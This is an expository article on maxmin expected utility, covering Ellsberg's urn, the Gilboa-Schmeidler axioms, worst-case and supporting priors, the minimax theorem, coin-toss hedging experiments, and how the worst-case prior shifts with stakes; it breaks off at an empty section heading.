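# The worst-case prior behind a maxmin expected utility choice

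## Maxmin expected utility and the set of priors

Maxmin expected utility (MEU) is a rule for choosing when the decision maker cannot or will not assign a single probability to each possible event. The decision maker instead holds a set of probability distributions, works out how well each option does on average under every distribution in the set, and takes the option whose lowest average is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its formal foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* by showing which patterns of preference amount to following it. The *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published the paper in 1989. Statisticians and philosophers also call the rule Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues did in 2003. It remains one of the standard models of its kind. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026)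 presents it alongside Choquet expected utility, in which the weights on events need not add up like probabilities, and a model that puts a probability distribution over the candidate distributions.

All of these depart from the ordinary theory of expected utility, which has few parts. A *state* is one way the world may be. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state: a bet on a horse pays out in the states where the horse wins and loses the stake in the others. The acts on offer make up a *menu*. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, on a scale that reflects how the decision maker ranks gambles with known odds, and a *prior* p is a probability distribution over the states. The expected utility of an act f under p is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

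E_p[u(f)] = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), with the sum running over all states s.

An expected-utility maximizer has one prior and chooses the act with the highest expected utility under it. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage set out conditions on preferences under which a person acts as though they had exactly one prior. An observer can then infer the prior from the person's bets, even if the person declines to state it. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads gives rain a probability above one half.

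### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices for which this inference fails. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the chooser. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser first picks between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

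People very often choose red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. Red wins with probability 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3, while the chance of red-or-yellow could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Economists use Ellsberg's word *ambiguity* for uncertainty that the decision maker does not describe with a single prior.

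No prior produces both preferences. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0; the choice of numbers makes no difference because there are only two prizes. Strictly preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Strictly preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). These requirements contradict each other, so, as Ellsberg pointed out, expected utility does not fit such preferences even approximately.

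Someone who gives each colour probability 1/3 is indifferent within each pair, and could happen to take the known odds both times. Such ties don't explain another preference Ellsberg reported: many people still prefer red to yellow after one red ball is removed. The urn then holds 29 red balls out of 89, so an expected-utility maximizer with this preference gives yellow a probability of at most 29/89. Most people treat black and yellow alike, so the same limit applies to black. But black and yellow together make up 60 of the 89 balls, so their probabilities must sum to 60/89, which is more than the 58/89 these limits allow.

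Ellsberg collected his answers informally, largely from fellow theorists, who did not all agree. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the standard axioms. Savage, by Ellsberg's account, broke them and on reflection wanted to keep doing so. According to Machina and Siniscalchi's handbook survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), experimenters have since confirmed the usual pattern.

### The minimum over a set of priors

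Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the chooser has too little information about the black and yellow balls to form a prior, and so treats a whole set of priors as possible. Call this *prior set* C. It is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. The rule is:

choose the act f in the menu that maximizes min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

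A prior in C that gives f its lowest expected utility is a *minimizing prior* for f. For the urn, Machina and Siniscalchi let C contain every prior that fits the description, so P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = b and P(yellow) = 2/3 − b, where b can be any number from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Expected utility if P(black) = b | Lowest value over C | Minimizing prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | every prior in C |
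| Black | b | 0 | b = 0 (no black balls) |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | b = 2/3 (no yellow balls) |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | every prior in C |

The rule ranks red over black, 1/3 to 0, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, 2/3 to 1/3, which matches the choices people usually make. The chooser values the bet on black as if all sixty balls of uncertain color were yellow, and the bet on red or yellow as if all sixty were black, although both cannot be true of the same urn. Because the minimizing prior can change from act to act, the rule can reproduce a pattern of choices that no single prior fits.

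An event's *lower* and *upper probability* are the lowest and highest probabilities that the priors in C assign to it. For black, these are 0 and 2/3. A bet with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing has a maxmin expected utility equal to the lower probability of winning.

This prior set is so extreme that the chooser values the bet on red or yellow no more than the bet on red alone, even though the first bet also wins on yellow. A smaller set can avoid this and keep the Ellsberg choices. If b runs from l to h, the bet on black is worth l and the bet on red or yellow is worth 1 − h. The Ellsberg choices then require l below 1/3 and h above 1/3, and the bet on red or yellow is worth more than the bet on red alone if h is below 2/3.

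Ellsberg's proposal leads to such a range. He supposed that a person has a best-estimate prior but limited confidence in it, and scores each act by a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the priors that still seem reasonable. In his worked case the best estimate gives each colour 1/3, the reasonable priors are those in the table, and the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. The bet on black then scores 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12, and the bet on red or yellow scores 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 5/12. A maxmin chooser whose priors have b running from 1/12 to 7/12 gets the same scores, so Machina and Siniscalchi treat Ellsberg's rule as, in effect, a special case of MEU.

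### The worst prior and the worst outcome

Maxmin expected utility differs from maximin over outcomes, a cruder rule that picks the act whose worst outcome is best. The cruder rule is usually named after the statistician Abraham Wald. It cannot explain the choices in the urn example, because all four bets pay $0 at worst, so someone who compared only worst outcomes would be indifferent within each pair. Ellsberg made this point and added that a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes does no better, since all four bets also pay $100 at best.

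The two rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a venture has utility 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, a safe alternative has utility 50, and every prior in C puts the probability of failure between 1 and 5 percent. The minimizing prior puts it at 5 percent, which gives the venture an expected utility of 95, so a maxmin expected utility chooser takes the venture. A chooser who looks only at worst outcomes compares 0 with 50 and takes the safe alternative, however small the chance of failure.

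The two rules coincide when C contains every prior. One of those priors puts all its probability on the state where f does worst, so the lowest expected utility of f is the utility of its worst outcome. With finitely many states, the rules coincide only when C contains every prior. An act with utility 0 in one state and 1 in all the others has a worst outcome with utility 0, but MEU gives the act the value 0 only if some prior in C makes that one state certain. If C contains such a prior for each state, then it contains every other prior too, because it is convex. Ellsberg called such a condition "complete ignorance" and thought it rare or nonexistent. The person at the urn is not completely ignorant, because they know that exactly a third of the balls are red.

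Wald's work also has a closer link to MEU. In a statistical problem, the experimenter faces a set of possible distributions for the data. Wald recommended minimizing the greatest expected loss over that set when no prior over the distributions is available. Gilboa and Schmeidler observed that if C is this set of distributions, their axioms imply Wald's criterion. The important distinction is therefore between minimizing over outcomes and minimizing over distributions of outcomes.

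### The axioms

Few people carry out the calculation in the formula, but the axioms state what someone's preferences must look like for the formula to fit them. Gilboa and Schmeidler let acts yield lotteries with known odds, so that two acts can be mixed. In every state, the half-and-half mixture of f and g gives a fair coin toss between what f gives and what g gives. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state.

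Four of the six axioms are common to most theories of choice. The decision maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive. Preferences are continuous, meaning that if f is better than g and g is better than h, then a mixture of f and h that is nearly all f is better than g, and one that is nearly all h is worse than g. Preferences are monotonic, so an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Finally, the decision maker is not indifferent among all acts.

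Ordinary expected utility adds an independence axiom: f is better than g if and only if a mixture of f with any third act h is better than the same mixture of g with h. The Ellsberg choices violate this axiom, which can be shown without assigning probabilities to the colours. A half-and-half mixture of the bet on red and the bet on black or yellow gives a 50 percent chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. So does a half-and-half mixture of the bet on black and the bet on red or yellow, which means the two mixtures are the same act. But people who make the Ellsberg choices prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, so independence would require them to strictly prefer this act to itself.

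Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom to *certainty independence*, which limits h to constant acts, and added an axiom about hedging. They argued that certainty independence is easier to accept because a person can picture a mixture with a constant more readily than a mixture with an arbitrary act, and so is less likely to reverse a preference. A constant act also offers no hedge, because it has the same utility k under every prior. If V(f) is the lowest expected utility of f, mixing f with the constant act in proportions α and 1 − α gives the value αV(f) + (1 − α)k. The values of all the acts being compared change in the same way, so their ranking stays the same.

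*Uncertainty aversion* covers mixtures that do hedge. If the decision maker is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, with the prior set in the table, the bet on black and a similar bet on yellow are each worth 0, since the urn may hold no balls of that colour. A fair coin toss between the two bets is worth b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2 = 1/3 under every prior, because black and yellow balls together always make up two thirds of the urn. More generally, the lowest value of an average is never below the average of the lowest values, since the same prior must apply to both acts.

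Certainty independence is the more open to dispute of the two. Machina and Siniscalchi note reasons to weaken or drop it, and several later models do so. The built-in lotteries are convenient but not essential, since Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, derived the same rule for acts that yield plain prizes. They used trade-offs between prizes to mark off equal steps of utility. They read uncertainty aversion as a weak preference for smoothing utility across states, which leaves a person less exposed to doubt about the probabilities.

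### What the theorem delivers

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a nonempty, closed, convex set of priors C such that the decision maker ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and C is unique if the decision maker strictly prefers some act to another.

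Their proof builds C from priors that each minimize the expected utility of some act. The decision maker finds each act f exactly as good as some constant act, and the value of f, V(f), is the utility of that constant act. Certainty independence ensures that multiplying an act's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes its value in the same way. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. A separation theorem, which finds a plane between two convex sets that do not overlap, then gives a prior for each act f. Under this prior, the expected utility of f is exactly V(f), and that of any other act g is at least V(g). C is the smallest closed convex set that contains all these priors.

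Uniqueness also follows from separation. If two sets of priors differ, one contains a prior p that the other lacks. There is then an act f whose expected utility under p is below its lowest expected utility over the set without p. Some constant act has a utility between these two values. A person who minimizes over the set containing p prefers the constant act, while a person who minimizes over the other set prefers f, so the two sets represent different preferences.

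The convexity of C is partly a convention. A person who entertained only the two priors b = 0 and b = 2/3 would choose the same way as someone who entertained every prior between them, because an average of two priors never gives an act a lower expected utility than both do. Preferences therefore determine C only once all averages of its priors are included. But preferences determine more than the lower probability of each event. Suppose someone knows only that the second of three states is at least twice as probable as the third. The lower probabilities then imply only that the third state has probability at most 1/3. They allow the prior (2/3, 0, 1/3), which the person has ruled out.

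Uniqueness in this sense assumes a complete ranking of all acts, which is far more than anyone could observe. It also doesn't settle whether C represents what the person believes or how cautious they are.

### Minimizing priors and supporting priors

The phrase "worst-case prior" can refer to a minimizing prior or a supporting prior. A *minimizing prior* is one in C under which a particular act has its lowest expected utility. A *supporting prior* is one under which the chosen act has the highest expected utility in its menu, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with that prior could have made the same choice.

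In the urn example, the prior that minimizes the expected utility of the maxmin choice does not support that choice. The chooser must pick between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black. With the prior set in the table, the lowest expected utilities of these bets are 1/3 and 0 respectively, so the maxmin choice is red or yellow. Its minimizing prior is b = 2/3, but anyone who held that prior would bet on black, which would have a two-in-three chance of winning. Only priors with b no higher than 1/2 support the choice of red or yellow.

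Savage's theory lets an observer attribute a probability to people who never state one, but Ellsberg's pair of strict preferences rules out that attribution. A single choice from a single menu is a weaker test, and the choice of red or yellow over black passes it because many ordinary priors would lead to the same bet. Someone who refuses to name a probability and follows the maxmin rule instead always evaluates the chosen act at some minimizing prior, but that prior need not justify choosing it. Justifying the choice by a probability requires a supporting prior, and whether one exists depends on the menu.

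## When a maxmin choice is also optimal under a single prior

When a maxmin chooser picks between two acts, some expected-utility maximizer would always make the same choice. With three acts this can fail, unless the menu also includes mixtures of the acts. The examples here have two states, so a prior is a single number p, the probability of state 1. All payoffs are in utility.

### Two acts

Suppose the chooser picks f over g, and write V(f) for the lowest expected utility of f over C. Let q be a minimizing prior for g, the rejected act. Then

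E_q[u(f)] ≥ V(f) ≥ V(g) = E_q[u(g)].

The first inequality holds because the expected utility of f under q is at least its minimum over C, and the second holds because the chooser picked f. The equality holds because q minimizes the expected utility of g. So f is at least as good as g under q, which makes q a supporting prior for f. The proof needs only a prior in C that minimizes the expected utility of g, and one always exists when C is closed and there are finitely many states. In the urn example, the chooser took red or yellow over black. The expected utility of the bet on black is lowest under the prior that the urn has no black balls, and anyone who believed that would make the same choice.

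A maxmin choice can be optimal under some prior in the set C without being optimal under the prior that minimizes its own expected utility. Suppose f pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, g pays 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 1, and C contains every prior that gives state 1 a probability p from 0.4 to 0.8. The lowest value of f is 4, at p = 0.4, and the lowest value of g is 2, at p = 0.8, so the chooser takes f. But g is better at p = 0.4, where it is worth 6 and f is worth 4, while f is better at p = 0.8, where it is worth 8 and g is worth 2. Pessimism about g justifies choosing f, because state 1 may be very likely, which would be bad for g and good for f.

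### Three acts

On a longer menu, the same proof shows that, for each rejected act, the chosen act is at least as good under some prior. But that prior may differ between rejected acts, and under it a third act may be better than both the chosen act and the rejected one.

C now runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the menu also includes an act h that pays 4 in either state. The table also shows a half-and-half mixture of f and g, which is not yet on the menu.

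| Act | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.5 | Value at p = 0.8 | Lowest value over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| g | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half f, half g | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The maxmin choice from f, g and h is h, but an expected-utility maximizer would never choose h, whatever their prior. At p = 0.8, the minimizing prior for g, h is worth 4 and g is worth 2, but f is worth 8. At p = 0.2, the minimizing prior for f, h beats f, but g is worth 8. At any p, f and g are worth 10p and 10(1 − p), which add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. Adding priors to C therefore would not make h optimal under any of them.

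Schervish and colleagues used a scaled-down version of this menu to distinguish the maxmin rule from two other decision rules, E-admissibility and maximality. E-admissibility permits only acts that are best under some prior in C, so it rules out h. Maximality rules out an act only if a single alternative beats it under every prior in C. It permits h, because f beats h only when p is above 0.4 and g beats h only when p is below 0.6.

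A critic of h can prove that either f or g is better, but can't say which without assigning a probability to state 1, which the chooser declines to do. Schervish and colleagues proved that when C is closed, if an act isn't best under any prior in C, some mixture of acts that are each best under one of those priors is better under all of them. Here, any mixture that puts a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on f is worth more than 4 under every prior in C, so the critic can recommend one such mixture over h without specifying p.

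If the menu includes all the mixtures, the maxmin choice is the half-and-half mixture. It is worth 5 under every prior in C, so every prior in C minimizes its value. Only p = 0.5 supports it, because f is worth more than 5 when p is higher and g is worth more than 5 when p is lower. Even at p = 0.5, the mixture only ties with f and g. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) explain in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* that under a fixed prior, the value of a randomized act is an average of the values of the acts it mixes, so randomizing never beats the best of them. Someone sure that p = 0.5 would therefore be indifferent between the mixture and either act, while the maxmin chooser prefers the mixture because f and g alone could each be worth as little as 2.

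### The minimax theorem

The example follows a general pattern. Let M be the menu and U(f, p) the expected utility of act f under prior p. Whatever M and C are like, as long as the maxima and minima exist,

max over f of min over p of U(f, p) ≤ min over p of max over f of U(f, p).

On the left, the chooser commits to an act and then faces the prior in C that is worst for that act. On the right, the chooser learns the prior before choosing the best act for it, and the prior is the one in C that makes the expected utility of that best act lowest. Learning the prior first cannot hurt the chooser, so the right side is at least as large as the left. With only f, g and h available, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5. With the mixtures added, both sides are 5.

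Grünwald and Dawid treat the problem as a zero-sum game between a decision maker and Nature, in which Nature's move does not depend on the act. A *saddle point* of the game is an act f\* and a prior p\* such that

U(f, p\*) ≤ U(f\*, p\*) ≤ U(f\*, p) for every f in M and every p in C.

The left inequality implies that f\* is a best act under p\*, so p\* is a supporting prior. The right inequality implies that p\* is also a minimizing prior for f\*. The minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point when M and C are both convex and compact. With finitely many states, compact means closed and bounded.

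The proof is short when C consists of all weighted averages of a finite list of priors q₁, …, q_J, as in Chamberlain's *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* (2000). Let f\* be the maxmin act and V its lowest expected utility.

1. Describe each act f by its expected utilities under the listed priors, U(f, q₁), …, U(f, q_J). This makes each act a point in J-dimensional space. Mixing two acts averages their points, so the points for all the acts in M form a convex set S.
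2. Let T be the set of points whose coordinates are all greater than V. No act has its point in T, since its lowest expected utility over C would then be greater than V, and V is the highest that any act achieves.
3. S and T are convex and do not overlap, so a plane separates them. In other words, there are weights w₁, …, w_J, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the coordinates is never higher in S than in T. None of the weights is negative, because raising a coordinate with a negative weight would push the weighted sum in T down without limit. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
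4. Some points in T lie as close as one likes to the point (V, …, V), whose weighted sum is V. So the weighted sum w₁U(f, q₁) + … + w_J U(f, q_J) is at most V for every act f in M.
5. Let p\* be the average of the listed priors with these weights. It belongs to C because C is convex, and the weighted sum in step 4 is U(f, p\*). So no act on the menu is worth more than V under p\*.
6. The maxmin act f\* is worth at least V under every prior in C, so it is worth exactly V under p\*. No act does better under p\*, and no prior in C takes f\* any lower.

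The three-act menu fails at step 1. If the listed priors are 0.2 and 0.8, the points for f, g and h are (2, 8), (8, 2) and (4, 4), and T contains every point with both coordinates above 4. None of the three points is in T, but the midpoint between f and g, (5, 5), is in T, so no straight line can separate the three points from T.

Statisticians call p\* the *least favourable* distribution, meaning the prior in C under which the best available act is worth least. In the example, someone who knew p could get the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. So p\* is the worst prior for a person who can choose an act knowing the prior. A minimizing prior is the worst one for an act already chosen, and at a saddle point p\* is also a minimizing prior for the act chosen there.

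The theorem shows that the maxmin act is optimal under a least favourable prior, but an act that is optimal under that prior need not be maxmin. At p = 0.5, f is also a best act, yet its lowest value over C is only 2. Chamberlain shows that an act that is best under p\* is the maxmin act, and p\* is least favourable, exactly when the act reaches its lowest value under every listed prior that has positive weight in p\*. The prior 0.5 weights 0.2 and 0.8 equally. The mixture meets the condition because it is worth 5 under both, while f fails because it is worth 2 under one and 8 under the other.

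### Where the conditions hold

If C is not convex, the supporting prior may lie outside it. If the chooser takes the minimum over only two priors, p = 0.2 from one adviser and p = 0.8 from another, the choices do not change and the supporting prior is still p = 0.5, but neither adviser holds it. Chamberlain regards the supporting prior as reasonable to the extent that the priors it averages are. Someone who thinks one of the advisers must be right might disagree.

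Compactness only becomes a difficulty when there are infinitely many states. The two sides of the inequality can then be equal, or approach the same limit, without any prior attaining that value. Delatte (2024), in *Some Existence Results for Maximin Priors in Statistical Minimax Theorems*, discusses the standard case of estimating the mean of a normal distribution when that mean could be any real number. With one observation of variance 1, squared error loss, and a normal prior of variance τ² for the mean, the smallest achievable expected loss is τ²/(1 + τ²). As τ² grows, this rises towards 1, the expected loss from simply reporting the observation. No prior reaches 1, so no prior is least favourable. Delatte proves that a least favourable prior exists, under some further conditions, if the unknown quantity lies in a closed and bounded range or if the priors have suitably bounded moments.

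In most applications, the demanding condition is that the menu be convex. Some menus are convex, or do as well as if they were, without randomization. For example, an investor can split money equally between two assets, f and g. If the investor is risk averse, the split is at least as good in every state as a coin toss between f and g.

Forecasting is another example. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Whether or not it rains, the average of two forecasts scores at least as high as the average of their scores, so she gains nothing from randomizing. If her priors put the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.9, the maxmin forecast is 0.6, which is also the minimizing prior and the supporting prior. This illustrates Grünwald and Dawid's main theme, since 0.6 is the prior in the set with the greatest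 entropy, meaning the most uncertainty about the outcome.

Data can also make a maxmin choice optimal under a single prior. In a textbook chapter, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a decision maker sees data and must say which of two statistical models produced them. Each cut-off for the evidence gives a different pair of error probabilities, and these pairs form a smooth frontier. When the rewards for identifying either model are equal and no prior is excluded, the maxmin cut-off makes a correct answer equally likely under both models. Its expected utility is then the same under every prior, so every prior minimizes that expected utility. But the cut-off is optimal under only one of them, which is determined by the slope of the frontier at that point. In the chapter's example, this prior puts probability 0.5 on each model, and it shifts if the rewards change.

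Writers disagree about how much authority the supporting prior deserves. I. J. Good held in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable if the set contains only reasonable priors, which suggests computing p\* and asking whether one could believe it. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* endorses this check but treats p\* as a device for finding a robust decision, not as a probability that the decision maker holds with confidence, partly because p\* depends on the utility function and the available acts. This reading is safer because the theorem's proof constructs p\* from the menu as well as from C.

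### Tossing a coin as a hedge

Many choices are between acts that the chooser can't split, average or make dependent on data. The menu then becomes convex only if the chooser can randomize, and whether randomizing removes ambiguity has been disputed since Ellsberg's paper.

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same year, 1961. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito 2011) recounts his argument that a person facing an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whichever colour is drawn, the coin picks it half the time, which turns an ambiguous bet into one with known odds. In the three-act example, the same coin gives an expected 5 in each state, while h gives only 4.

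If Raiffa is right, ambiguity aversion loses much of its practical effect. For example, *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can exploit an ambiguity-averse worker by leaving the terms of pay ambiguous, but it also proves that this advantage disappears if the worker can randomize over actions.

The main reply concerns the order of events. Saito points out that someone who tosses the coin before the ball is drawn still has to face an ambiguous bet once the coin has landed. In the three-act example, the coin sends the chooser to f or to g, and each has a lowest value of 2. There are therefore two ways to value the coin toss:

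- Average over the coin first, then take the minimum over C: the lowest value of ½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1 − p) is 5.
- Take the minimum for each act first, then average over the coin: ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2.

Anscombe and Aumann's framework includes an axiom, *reversal of order*, under which a person is indifferent between tossing the coin before the state resolves and tossing it after. Under that axiom, the coin between f and g is worth 5. Saito drops the axiom and derives a rule that gives weight δ to the first calculation and 1 − δ to the second, so the coin is worth 5δ + 2(1 − δ), or 2 + 3δ. Someone who follows this rule prefers the coin to h only if δ is above 2/3. Raiffa's position corresponds to δ = 1.

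The first calculation uses the same p whether the coin lands heads or tails. The second uses p = 0.2 after heads, when the chooser holds f, and p = 0.8 after tails, when the chooser holds g. The second makes sense if the probabilities could still change in response to the coin, but it is hard to justify for an urn filled yesterday. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model this distinction by having Nature choose a set of priors before the person moves and a prior from that set afterwards. If Nature has already fixed p, the coin is worth 5. If Nature has fixed only the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the coin is worth 2. If Nature has fixed whether p lies between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.8, the coin is worth 3.5 in either case, since one of the two acts can fall to 2 and the other no lower than 5. The coin is then only a partial hedge, and h is still the better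 choice.

Tossing a coin to choose between bets could even make a person worse off. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and can bet on the temperature in either city. If this person tosses a coin to choose between the two bets, they still face an ambiguous bet, and they have to think about both cities. In the model, the person can narrow down the set of priors through mental effort, and chooses the set that gives the highest maxmin value after subtracting the disutility of that effort. They can concentrate on one city when they evaluate a single bet, but they must use one set of priors for both bets when they evaluate the coin toss, so the coin toss is never worth more than the better bet alone.

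The hedge also requires commitment. Suppose the coin lands heads, so the plan is to take f. If C hasn't changed, f now has a lowest value of 2, and the chooser would rather have h. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, note that an ambiguity-averse person in this position would want to keep tossing the coin and might end up with the unambiguous bet. Someone or something therefore has to enforce the result of the toss. Raiffa's defenders can answer that the inability to stick to a good plan is a weakness in the chooser and doesn't show that the plan is bad. But the weakness still affects which acts the chooser has to choose from, because a mixture that the chooser will abandon is not really available.

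### What people do with the coin

Kuzmics and colleagues tested the coin on a menu with the same structure as f, g and h. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made one bet on white, green or yellow, and won $10 if they were right. A bet on white is not optimal under any prior, because it wins with probability 0.49 and at least one of green and yellow must have a probability of at least 0.5.

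Some groups had a fourth option, a bet on green or yellow decided by a coin that a fellow student would toss after drawing the balls. Some groups also watched short videos before choosing. One video explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball comes up. The other explained that after either result of the toss, the odds of winning are unknown. Groups without the fourth option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

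| Videos | White, no coin bet on offer | White, coin bet on offer | Coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% of 54 |
| For the coin | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% of 48 |
| Against the coin | not tested | 41% of 44 | 41% of 44 |
| Both | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% of 56 |

Without videos, the coin bet made little difference to the share betting on white (p-value 0.40). With both videos, 58 percent bet on white without the coin bet and 23 percent with it, a gap far too large to attribute to chance, although the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data. The videos added no information about the payoffs, so Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many students had not understood the problem from the standard description. Those who had heard both sides mostly behaved as the minimax theorem would suggest, taking the mixture when it was a real option and white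 when it was not. All the theories have trouble explaining the 23 percent who still bet on white. Saito's and Ke and Zhang's reasons for distrusting the coin toss don't apply, because it came after the draw.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) examines the common experimental practice of asking for several choices and paying for one at random, which itself randomizes among the choices. In the experiment, one bag held a red and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity. In the control group of 84, each person picked a colour and chose one bag, and 50 percent took the known bag. Participants outside the control group chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die determined which choice counted. Taking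 the unknown bag both times therefore gave them an even chance of €10.20, whatever the bag contained.

When the die roll came after the chips were drawn, 25.3 percent of people took the known bag both times, compared with 28.7 percent when it came before anyone chose, with 87 people in each group. Both shares were well below 50 percent, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse people treated the payment rule as a hedge, and that the order of die and draw hardly mattered to them. Blind guessing would also produce 50 percent in the control and 25 percent in the other groups, but it would make all four combinations of bags equally common. *Randomize at your own Risk*, the working-paper version (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021), reports unequal counts when the die came last, with 22 people choosing the known bag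 twice, 35 choosing the unknown bag twice, and 24 and 6 choosing the two mixed patterns.

Earlier evidence on timing is harder to interpret. Saito reports that in an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler, 35 people strictly preferred randomization after the draw to an ambiguous bet. Of these, 6 also liked randomization before the draw, 17 were indifferent to it and 12 disliked it. Saito takes this as a sign that people differ in δ. Kuzmics and colleagues, who review the same experiment and two others, conclude that people do not care about the timing. With so few people, either interpretation is possible, but the 12 who disliked randomization before the draw do not fit Raiffa's argument in either case.

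Baillon and colleagues ran a follow-up with 215 people to test whether the timing of Nature's move is what matters. They filled the unknown bag after the randomization, which should make the hedge useless in Saito's and Ke and Zhang's models. The share choosing the known bag was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than without it, but the evidence is weak (p-value 0.093), and the pandemic cut the study short. They also compared single choices made before and after the bag was filled. If people had been randomizing mentally, filling the bag later should have spoiled the hedge and led more of them to choose the known bag, but there was no sign of that. People seem to use a randomizing device when someone else supplies and enforces it, but rarely seem to invent one. An analyst who adds every mixture to the menu and then infers a supporting prior may therefore be attributing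 a probability to someone who chose h from only three options.

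## How the worst-case prior shifts with stakes, options and new information

A supporting prior depends on the payoffs, the rest of the menu and the prior set C, so the same person can make two maxmin choices with different supporting priors even if C stays the same. A maxmin chooser who updates C after news about the state may also no longer want to carry out a plan that looked best beforehand.

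### Changing the stakes

In the earlier two-state example, f pays 10 in state 1, g pays 10 in state 2, and the probability p of state 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. When all mixtures of f and g were available, the maxmin choice was the half-and-half mixture. The only prior at which this mixture maximizes expected utility is p = 1/2.

Now suppose g pays only 5. A mixture with weight w on f pays 10w in state 1 and 5(1 − w) in state 2. The chooser does best when these are equal, at w = 1/3, which gives 10/3 in either state. As before, a prior can support the mixture only if f and g are equally good under it. This requires 10p = 5(1 − p), so p = 1/3.

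More generally, if f pays a and g pays b, the supporting probability of state 1 is b/(a + b), as long as this lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. With a = 10, it falls towards 0.2 as b falls towards 2.5. When b is below 2.5, f is better than g under every prior in C, so the chooser takes f.

When g's payoff drops from 10 to 5, the chooser puts more weight on g, 2/3 instead of 1/2, because it now takes more of g to make up for f's zero payoff in state 2. An expected-utility maximizer with a fixed prior would never respond this way. An observer who read the supporting prior as a belief would have to conclude that the cut made the chooser think state 2 was more likely.

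Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's model-selection example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows the same effect. Let v₁ be the decision maker's reward for correctly naming model 1 as the source of the data, and v₂ the reward for correctly naming model 2. Suppose the rule is to name model 1 whenever the data are at least K times as probable under model 1 as under model 2. This rule is optimal for someone whose prior probabilities π₁ and π₂ for the models satisfy

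π₁/π₂ = v₂/(v₁K).

With equal rewards and no prior excluded, the maxmin rule has K = 1 and the worst-case prior is (0.50, 0.50). Halving v₂ moves the worst-case prior to (0.22, 0.78). If K stayed at 1, the formula would give (0.33, 0.67), because a person who weighs the evidence evenly despite the smaller reward for naming model 2 must think model 2 twice as probable. But K also rises, because the maxmin rule equalizes the expected reward under the two models and so must now identify model 2 correctly twice as often as model 1. This requires stronger evidence for naming model 1, which raises K to about 1.8 and lowers π₁ further.

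The prior behind a rule changes with the rewards, even if the rule stays the same. In the chapter's figures, a rule that correctly identifies model 1 in 90 percent of cases corresponds to a prior probability of 0.68 for model 1 when the rewards v₁ and v₂ are equal, and 0.51 when v₂ is half of v₁. An observer of the rule therefore can't infer a prior without knowing the rewards. A penalty for moving away from a baseline prior keeps the worst-case prior closer to the baseline, but the worst-case prior still depends on the rewards.

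### Changing the options

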